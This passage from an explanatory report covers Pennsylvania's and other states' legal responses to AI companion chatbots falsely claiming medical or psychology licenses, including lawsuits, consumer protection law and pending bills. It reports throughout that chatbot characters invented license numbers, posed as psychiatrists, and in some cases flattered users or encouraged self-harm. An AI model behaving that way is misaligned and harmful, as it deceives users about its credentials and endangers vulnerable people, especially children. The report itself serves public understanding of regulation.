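One false claim can also be enough for an injunction. Under the provision in FindLaw's *Single act evidence of practice*, the state doesn't have to prove a general course of conduct. This would suit a case like the one about Emilie, which rests on a single conversation. The State Board of Accountancy would presumably request the injunction.

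The state can punish a first false claim to be a CPA without a full hearing. The Pennsylvania Code's *Schedule of civil penalties-accountants* sets a $1,000 penalty for a first unlawful use of the title and calls for formal action after that. In a formal case, the board could seek up to $10,000 per violation. These texts date from January 2025, and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act of Jun. 30, 2025, P.L. 85, No. 27* (2025) later amended the CPA Law, so some details may have changed.

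A legal case against a fake CPA might therefore be easier to make than one against a fake psychiatrist. The rule plainly covers companies, and the state wouldn't have to show that a conversation counted as accounting. The case would be less urgent, though, since bad tax advice rarely puts anyone in immediate danger.

### No public action outside medicine

As of early December 2026, the task force's public actions appear to concern only medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State brought its suit on behalf of the Board of Medicine alone, even though Emilie gave a license number in the format used for psychologists. In Carnegie, Shapiro described a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed mental health professional, which could mean a profession other than medicine. He didn't specify the profession, and no separate case about that chatbot has become public.

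White tested only doctor characters, and nobody appears to have published a Pennsylvania test of whether the same services would produce a false nursing or accounting license. They probably would, since the model fills in each role in the same way.

The Board of Psychology would be an obvious candidate for the next case. In June 2026, its members gave a presentation at the state psychological association's convention. The slides, *Board of Psychology* (McAleer, Zehrung and colleagues, 2026), list only one current issue before the board, updates to the licensing exam, and don't mention chatbots. This suggests that chatbots weren't yet a major part of the board's public business, but it is weak evidence about what investigators were doing, because investigations are confidential.

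The board also had four of its nine seats vacant. The psychologists' act requires at least four votes for a fine, so four of the five remaining members would have had to agree. An injunction would be easier to start in one respect, since the Commissioner can ask for it without the board. The department already has a lawyer with relevant experience in Todd Kriner, the prosecutor assigned to the Board of Psychology, who is listed as one of the state's attorneys in the petition against Character Technologies.

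## What Pennsylvania has done beyond the first lawsuit

By early December 2026, seven months after the state sued Character Technologies, no second lawsuit, settlement or fine against a chatbot company had become public. The legislature doesn't appear to have enacted any of the chatbot rules Governor Shapiro asked for. Attorney General Dave Sunday, who enforces the consumer protection law, has signed letters and a bankruptcy filing about chatbots but doesn't seem to have sued a company that makes them.

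### The promises and the record

When the state announced the suit in May, Schmidt said his department would "continue to take action to protect the public from misleading or unlawful practices," and Shapiro said Pennsylvania would keep "holding bad actors accountable." Neither named another company or gave a date. It was still reasonable to expect more, because the Governor's Office called the suit the first enforcement action from the investigation and had said in February that the administration was working with Sunday on "enforcement actions."

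The task force had about ten cases under review in March, and the department had received 18 complaints by early May. When it announced the suit, the Governor's Office said only that the task force had begun tracking the matters it was reviewing. No later figures appear to be public, so it is unclear how many of the ten cases remain open.

Pennsylvania probably has not sued a second company, because lawsuits are generally public, the Governor's Office publicized the first one widely, and there has been no news of another. The department also publishes its boards' disciplinary actions every month. But complaints and investigations are confidential by law, so the public record would look the same whether the department was investigating five companies or had dropped every case. Warning letters and companies' promises to change their products could also stay private.

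In June, White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* quoted Shapiro's spokesperson, Rosie Lapowsky, on technology that is "preying on our kids." Lapowsky repeated the Governor's May promise almost word for word but didn't mention the article's subject, false medical licenses.

The department may have good reasons to wait. A ruling for the state in the Character.AI case would make later cases much easier, while a ruling that a company can't violate the Medical Practice Act through a chatbot would defeat several suits at once. It makes sense to test a new legal theory on one defendant first. But the company's bankruptcy has made a ruling less likely, so the department could end up waiting indefinitely.

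Pennsylvania has taken no public action against Talkie, which hosts "Dr. Jenna," and this is harder to explain. A state investigator could have tried to repeat Spotlight PA's conversation with that character the day the article appeared. Perhaps one did, and the character behaved differently or the company agreed to fix it. Replika's statement about its "measures" is the only public sign that the suit changed another company's product, and it is too vague to be strong evidence.

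### How a complaint reaches the Attorney General

Governor Shapiro can't order a consumer protection case because Pennsylvania's voters elect the Attorney General separately. Shapiro is a Democrat, and Attorney General Sunday is a Republican. Their offices have agreed to share information about complaints and to refer each case to the agency with authority over it.

Sunday accepted this arrangement in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Embraces Collaboration in Combatting Harmful Tech, A.I*. He said each agency has its own "lanes of duty" under the law, but that they often overlap. Shapiro and Sunday also held a roundtable in March with legislators, educators, students and parents. Neither office has published the number of referrals, and no public case is known to have begun with a referral.

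If a parent reports a character that played a teenager's boyfriend and encouraged her to hurt herself, the task force should send the complaint to Attorney General Sunday, because the character never claimed a license. A complaint about a fake psychiatrist could go to both offices. The Board of Medicine could act on the false license while Sunday looked at whether the company had deceived its customers.

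### What the consumer protection law adds

The 1968 Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law forbids unfair or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. Its many examples include claiming that a person has an approval or status they don't have, or that a service has characteristics or benefits it lacks. The list ends with a general ban on other fraudulent or deceptive conduct that is likely to cause confusion or misunderstanding.

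A character's false claim to a medical license could fit any of these. The company might object, as it might under the Medical Practice Act, that a character isn't a person with a status. That objection wouldn't work against the general ban, which depends on whether the conduct is likely to mislead people.

Disclaimers matter more in a consumer protection case than in the Board of Medicine's suit. The board can argue that a false claim of authority is illegal whether or not anyone believes it. A court hearing a consumer protection claim would probably consider the impression the whole service makes on its users, including any notice that the characters are fictional. Character.AI, which puts a disclaimer in every chat, would have a better defense than a site that puts one only in its terms of service.

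The consumer protection law also covers what a company says about its own product. In August 2026, Sunday sued TikTok for misrepresenting its safeguards and content to get rated suitable for children as young as 13, according to Law360's *Pennsylvania AG Joins TikTok Child Harm Enforcement Blitz*. He could make a similar claim against a companion chatbot company that exaggerated its protections for children. That claim would rest on the company's own statements, avoiding much of the argument about whether the company or a user is responsible for a character's words.

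Both the consumer protection law and the Medical Practice Act let a court order a company to stop violating them. Under the consumer protection law, the court can also make the company return money it got through the violation. Someone who had paid Character.AI $9.99 a month for a year could get back up to $119.88, whereas fines under the licensing laws go to the state. Refunds wouldn't help the many people who use the free version, or compensate anyone whose illness got worse because of bad advice.

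The law has long allowed civil penalties of up to $1,000 for each willful violation, or $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older. These are smaller than the $10,000 fines that the licensing boards can impose. A company that disobeys an injunction can owe up to $5,000 for each violation, which would give the state some leverage if a character kept claiming a license after a court forbade it.

The Attorney General can also settle a matter without a full lawsuit by accepting an "assurance of voluntary compliance," a written promise that his office files with a court. This might suit a company like Kindroid, which has acknowledged that its model invents license numbers. The company could promise to block those numbers, and the state wouldn't have to prove that a chatbot can practice medicine.

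Customers can also sue under the law if they bought a service for personal use and lost money because of the deception. They can recover their loss or $100, whichever is more, and a judge may triple their actual damages. Free users would have trouble suing because they bought nothing.

### What Sunday has done about chatbots

Most of Sunday's public work on chatbots has been through letters. In August 2025 he joined a coalition of 44 attorneys general in warning companies including Meta, OpenAI and Replika about harm to children (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition*, 2025). He later helped lead a group of 35 that demanded changes from xAI, whose chatbot Grok was producing sexual images of people without their consent (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI*).

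The letter closest to the task force's subject came in December 2025, two months before the task force existed. Sunday and three colleagues led 42 attorneys general in writing to 13 companies, including Character Technologies, Replika and Nomi AI. They asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They also asked the companies to meet with Pennsylvania and New Jersey and to commit to changes by January 16, 2026.

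Neither office seems to have published what the companies promised. In the following months, characters from Character.AI, Replika and Nomi gave false Pennsylvania license numbers to a state investigator or to Spotlight PA, so the letter's general demand for better safeguards hadn't fixed this problem. The companies may still have acted on the letter, which mainly concerned chatbots that flatter users, support their delusions or encourage self-harm.

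Sunday's remarks also focus on children. He said in April that chatbots are "sycophantic by design" and that some "root kids on who are contemplating suicide," according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026). This is a sensible priority for an office that can act where the licensing boards can't, but it means nobody in Pennsylvania has publicly used the consumer protection law against a chatbot's false credentials.

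Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. The eight include Iowa, Arizona and Montana (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Pennsylvania does not appear to have publicly announced a suit against OpenAI.

In October, Sunday and 39 other attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies. This is the closest he has come to a court fight with a chatbot company. According to the Illinois Attorney General, several states had been investigating the company since a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit and had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The Illinois Attorney General doesn't say whether Pennsylvania was one of those states.

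The 40 attorneys general set nine conditions for any buyer of the service and its users' data. The company then filed a standard sale contract that included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The states had also objected to the auction rules, but the judge indicated on October 30 that he would overrule their objections (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*).

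The remaining dispute is mostly about privacy. The states want the buyer to keep the company's original privacy commitments, which would protect the chat histories of roughly 21 million American accounts. More than 2 million of those belong to minors, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company responded in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. If that proves true, children's conversations will be safer, but characters could still claim to hold medical licenses under the new owner.

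### Shapiro's four proposals

In his February budget address, Shapiro asked the legislature to pass four rules for companion chatbots:

- Companies would have to verify users' ages and get parental consent.
- They would have to detect when children mention self-harm or violence against others, and direct them immediately to the appropriate authorities.
- They would have to remind users periodically that no human being is on the other side of the screen.
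- Companion chatbots could not produce sexually explicit or violent content featuring children.

None of the four would forbid a chatbot to claim a license. The reminders come closest, since a user who has just read that no human is present should be less likely to believe Emilie's claim to a medical career. The reminders would change more on other companion sites than on Character.AI, which already displays such notices.

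The proposal on sexual content overlaps with a law Shapiro signed in 2024 that bans people from possessing or distributing AI-generated sexual images of children. Sunday's office has charged several people with crimes involving such material. The proposal would also put a duty on the companies. White reported that Shapiro signed another law in 2025 against using AI to create someone's "digital likeness" without consent in order to defraud or injure. That law might apply to a chatbot that copied a real doctor's face or voice, but Emilie doesn't appear to copy anyone.

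### The Senate's SAFECHAT Act

The state Senate passed the SAFECHAT Act 49 to 1 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican from Montgomery County, also sponsored the 2024 and 2025 laws. The bill would require "clear and conspicuous" notices that AI companions aren't human, and frequent reminders during use. Chatbots would have to refer users who mention self-harm to a crisis service. Conversations with minors would have tighter restrictions.

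Pennycuick's bill therefore covers much of two of Shapiro's proposals, with some differences. Shapiro wanted companies to look for threats of violence as well as self-harm, and to send children to the authorities. The bill would send people to a crisis service instead, which may be less frightening for a teenager who only wants to talk.

Published descriptions of the bill mention no ban on false professional credentials. A company could obey the rule on reminders while its character kept claiming to be a psychiatrist, and the company might cite the reminders as evidence that nobody was deceived. That argument would probably help the company more in a consumer protection case than in one under the Medical Practice Act.

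The bill went to a House committee in March and still hadn't received a vote there in June.

### The House bill on children's chatbots

The House passed its own bill, sponsored by Chester County Democrat Melissa Shusterman, on September 28 by 133 votes to 70. All 103 Democrats and 30 Republicans voted for it. The bill would set safety procedures and disclosure rules for companies that run AI companions, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). The Attorney General would enforce it, with fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation.

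A fine of that size would matter even to a large company, because ten days of a single violation could cost $1 million, 100 times a licensing board's maximum fine for one violation.

Jason Ortitay, the top Republican on the House technology committee, objected that the bill would make companies "collect more information on everyone." To treat children differently, a company would have to ask every user's age and keep a record of which users are children. Ortitay called the bill "an important start" but wanted to fix this problem before it became law.

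The sale of Character.AI two months later made his concern look stronger. A company that knows a user is a child may also hold that child's most private conversations, and it may have to sell its assets if it goes bankrupt. But Character Technologies could promise to keep children's accounts out of the sale only because it had some way to identify them. A law could reduce the risk by requiring companies to delete the evidence of a user's age after checking it, though they would still need to keep the result.

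The bill's supporters described it as protection against sexual content and chatbots that fail to discourage suicide. None of the provisions described in published accounts would forbid a chatbot from falsely claiming to hold a license. After the vote, the bill went to the Senate.

### House Bill 1925 on AI in health care

House Bill 1925 concerns doctors, hospitals and insurers more than companion chatbots. Its sponsor, Arvind Venkat, is a Democrat from Allegheny County and a practicing physician. *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) reports that health care providers would have to disclose when they use AI, and that humans would have to make the substantive clinical and insurance decisions. Venkat argued that regulators are "flying blind" because they don't know when providers and insurers use AI.

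The House technology committee approved the bill 19 to 7 on May 5, the day the state announced its suit. Five Republicans voted for it. According to committee members, insurers and hospitals opposed the bill, while Attorney General Sunday, whose office would enforce it, supported it. Eric Nelson, a Republican from Westmoreland County, warned that a rule for Pennsylvania alone could "stifle opportunity" in a fast-changing field. There appears to be no public record of a vote by the full House.

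According to the Altoona Mirror, the bill would require medical advice written by AI to include a clear and prominent disclaimer and directions for reaching a human health care provider. If this applied to companion chatbots, a user who described symptoms of depression to a character like Emilie would then learn that the advice came from AI and where to find a real doctor. But if it applied only to health care providers and insurers, as Downard's account suggests, most companion chatbots would be exempt. Either way, the bill does not appear to ban chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed.

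### Why the bills stalled

Pennsylvania is one of only three states where different parties control the two legislative chambers, with Democrats holding the House and Republicans the Senate. The Senate passed its bill almost unanimously, but the bill stalled in the House, which passed its own six months later. The disagreement doesn't seem to be about whether to regulate chatbots, since many Republicans voted for the House bill.

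In 2025 the House voted 146 to 54 for a bill by Chris Pielli, a Democrat, that would have required companies to disclose AI-generated content, but the Senate never held a hearing on it. A similar measure, House Bill 95, got out of committee in May 2026 with only Democratic votes.

The legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, 2026. There appears to be no public report that the SAFECHAT Act, Shusterman's bill or House Bill 1925 had become law. Any bill that didn't become law by then has lapsed, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new session and win votes in both chambers.

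Lawmakers could also add a rule on false credentials in a new session. They may have left it out because the practice acts already forbid unlicensed people to claim a license. But those acts leave room to argue about whether a company is a "person," whether a false claim counts as practicing medicine, and whether the company is responsible for a character that a user made. A short amendment to the state's licensing code could settle all three questions by forbidding companies to offer a chatbot that claims a professional license. According to Downard, one bill in Congress would go further than any of Pennsylvania's by requiring chatbots to regularly disclose to all users that the chatbots have no professional credentials.

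## How other states pursue the same conduct

Other states have mostly relied on consumer protection suits and new chatbot laws rather than old laws against unlicensed practice. The approaches differ most in how they would treat chatbots that falsely claim a license, as Emilie did, and chatbots that give therapy without claiming one.

### Kentucky's suit against the same company

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on January 8, 2026, almost four months before Pennsylvania did. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. It is mainly about children. Coleman alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe while its characters exposed minors to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, and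 that it collected children's data without parental consent.

Kentucky Attorney General Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) contains only a few lines about false credentials. It alleges that characters with titles such as "psychologist," "therapist" and "doctor" gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree, and that in December 2024 the company chose to strengthen the disclaimers on such characters rather than ban them. If so, the company knew about characters like Emilie more than a year before Pennsylvania sued. That knowledge matters more in Kentucky, which can collect these civil penalties only for willful violations.

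To win on its main claim, Kentucky must show that the company engaged in unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. The company's statements are useful evidence. According to Coleman, it promised not to allow "impersonation of any kind," and Shazeer said in 2023 that the service would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. A character that poses as a psychiatrist appears to break the promise about impersonation, whether or not the conversation counts as medicine.

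Kentucky's law would therefore probably apply to Emilie, although the company could cite its disclaimers to argue that nobody was misled. The law could also cover a chatbot that gave therapy without claiming a license, because a practice can be unfair without involving a lie. But Kentucky's unfairness argument rests partly on substantial injury to consumers, and a single conversation with an investigator would be weak evidence of that. Coleman relies instead on the suicides of two children, news investigations and users' complaints. Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine, by contrast, can sue before anyone gets hurt.

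Kentucky is also seeking more than Pennsylvania is. Besides a permanent injunction, Coleman is asking for the company's unlawful profits and $2,000 for each willful violation. Each violation of an injunction could cost the company up to $25,000.

Coleman's suit may also withstand the company's bankruptcy better than Pennsylvania's. Unlike Pennsylvania, he asked for an injunction that covers the company's successors and sued the founders personally. The injunction might help against the buyer of Character.AI, though the buyer is asking the bankruptcy court to free it from past claims. A company's bankruptcy doesn't ordinarily protect individuals such as the founders.

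Kentucky was still adding to its case in the fall, when it alleged in a filing that Character.AI characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy four days after Horwitz's report. No ruling in Kentucky's case appears to be public, and Bot Mutiny found no answer from the company in *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

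### Florida and the suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Highlands County state court on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide.

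According to McDermott's lawyers, Florida claims that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT made people think it could diagnose medical conditions, and that some users relied on it for health decisions. This is the part of the suit closest to Pennsylvania's concern. Florida has to show that OpenAI's promotion was likely to mislead people, but not that ChatGPT ever claimed a license.

This theory would work against a therapy chatbot that doesn't claim to be licensed, as long as the company advertised it as able to treat people. If the company advertised it only as a friend to talk to, Florida would have much less evidence of deception, even if the conversations were identical. Florida could also use its law against a character like Emilie, but it would probably need to treat the character's words as Character Technologies' own, because the company describes its characters as fiction.

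Florida wants a court order requiring OpenAI to comply with the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices, which also allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The two sides argued for part of the summer over which court should hear the case, until a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

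On October 14, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's parental controls and break reminders. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, as Levy reported. That settlement helps explain why attorneys general find consumer protection suits attractive.

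In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misled consumers by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. The investigation had not led to a lawsuit by June 2026, according to McDermott, although Texas later sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. State regulators generally accept professionals using AI as an assistant, and they focus on products marketed as replacements for professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

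### Laws on what a chatbot may call itself

California already reserved certain words and letters for health care license holders. AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, makes those rules enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the reserved terms in its "advertising or functionality." The law also forbids terms suggesting that a licensed human is providing the system's advice or assessments.

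The licensing board for the profession concerned enforces AB 489 and can seek an injunction. The board has to prove only that the system used a forbidden term, not that anyone believed it or that the conversation amounted to practicing medicine. AB 489 sets no fine of its own, so any fine has to come from the older laws on professional titles. But it treats each use of a forbidden term as a separate violation, whereas Pennsylvania's licensing code is unclear about how to count violations.

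AB 489 would reach Emilie more easily than the Medical Practice Act does. Its words "develops or deploys" cover the company that built the model, which leaves less room to blame the user who created the character. The disclaimers tell users that characters aren't real people, so they might help the company against the rule on implying that a licensed human is involved. They would help less against the rule on reserved titles. AB 489 would not cover a chatbot that gave therapy without using a reserved title or implying that a professional was involved.

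Delaware's HB 191 forbids a "nonhuman entity," including an "agent powered by artificial intelligence," to use titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse." It also bars nonhuman entities from getting a health care license and from practicing medicine in the state, according to Cooley. Emilie's description, "Doctor of psychiatry," would probably violate the law. A therapy chatbot without a title would violate it only if its conversations counted as practicing medicine, which is also the difficult question in Pennsylvania.

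Delaware would have to enforce its law against the company behind a chatbot, because a chatbot can't pay a fine or obey a court order. The law's wording may allow this, since a company is also a nonhuman entity in the ordinary sense of the words, but California's reference to developers is clearer. Cooley's lawyers don't mention a special penalty or enforcer in the Delaware law, so the state's medical and nursing boards and its attorney general would presumably use their existing powers.

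Oregon has a law with nearly the same wording, but it covers only nursing titles, as National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) explains. It would apply to a character called "Sam, R.N." but not to one called "Dr. Emilie." Starting in July 2027, Nebraska and Idaho will require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. A company could comply with these laws and still offer a character that claims to have a medical license.

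### States that ban AI therapy

Ruder lists seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. But in their essay for The Hastings Center, Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen describe Tennessee's law as a restriction on mental health titles, which would make it closer to California's law than to a ban on therapy chatbots.

Bans on AI therapy most directly address chatbots that give therapy without claiming a license. Illinois passed its ban in August 2025. Companies there may offer therapy to the public only if a licensed professional conducts it, and the state's licensing agency can fine them up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's law, also from 2025, allows penalties of up to $15,000.

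The state still has to prove that the chatbot provided or offered therapy. Emilie's offer to assess a patient for depression would be good evidence. A companion chatbot that listens to a lonely user every night is harder to classify. Illinois also exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, so a company's description of its product can matter even under a law about conduct.

### Utah's agreement with ElizaChat

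Utah has tried supervising a company through what it calls a regulatory mitigation agreement, which it signed with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app. Under Utah law, such an agreement can reduce a company's fines and give it time to fix a violation before the state penalizes it. In return, the company operates on terms it has negotiated with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

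The state doesn't have to prove wrongdoing because the company comes forward voluntarily. This approach suits an app that provides something close to therapy and whose makers worry that it might count as unlicensed practice. The state can see how the app works and ask for changes before anyone files a complaint. However, officials may become reluctant to punish a company whose product they helped shape.

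The agreement would not have applied to Emilie, since Character Technologies had no such arrangement with Utah. For companies outside the program, Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act allows administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The act also prevents a company from defending itself against a consumer protection charge by saying that the AI made the statement, a rule that Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine does not have.

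### The federal order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also directs the White House to recommend a federal law that would override state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order itself doesn't cancel any state law.

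Laws written specifically for AI are the obvious targets of federal challenges. Cooley's lawyers think the survival of laws like Delaware's depends on whether those challenges succeed and whether Congress acts. But the order singles out laws that force AI models to change "truthful outputs," and a chatbot's claim to a medical license is false. Bans on AI therapy seem more exposed than bans on such claims because they can stop a chatbot from giving accurate advice. Utah's agreement is probably the least exposed, since it relaxes the rules for a company.

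A general licensing law is also less exposed to federal preemption than an AI-specific law, because it applies to everyone. The same is true of the consumer protection laws that Kentucky and Florida are using. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House proposed that states keep their power to enforce generally applicable laws, including fraud laws, against AI companies.

That protection might be incomplete, because the White House also proposed that states should not penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress adopted that rule, Character Technologies could blame the user who created Emilie, much as it might under Section 230.

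State laws on AI were still in effect in June, when Cooley reviewed them. As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law overriding them. There is no public sign of a federal challenge to Pennsylvania's suit or to any state law on chatbots' use of professional titles.

### Whether other licensing boards have followed

No other licensing board appears to have sued a chatbot company under a practice act. Boards in other states probably could, since McDermott's lawyers found similar prohibitions in virtually every state. In June, Cooley's lawyers thought Pennsylvania had given other boards a "roadmap," but that it was too early to predict a wave of cases. At least one private plaintiff has used the same theory, in the July suit that accused OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license.

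Boards have good reasons to hold back. Like Pennsylvania's department, they may want a ruling in the Character.AI case first. An attorney general can also seek penalties and address harm to children in the same suit, while a medical board is limited to medicine. A state acting against a large AI company will usually get more from a consumer protection case.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of the boards that license doctors, announced a working group in May 2026 to write recommendations and model guidelines for regulating AI tools "used in the practice of medicine." That phrase may refer mainly to tools that doctors use with their patients, so the guidelines could leave out companion chatbots. If the group does cover them, it could help boards most by explaining when a conversation with a chatbot becomes medical practice. The group does not appear to have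 published any recommendations yet.
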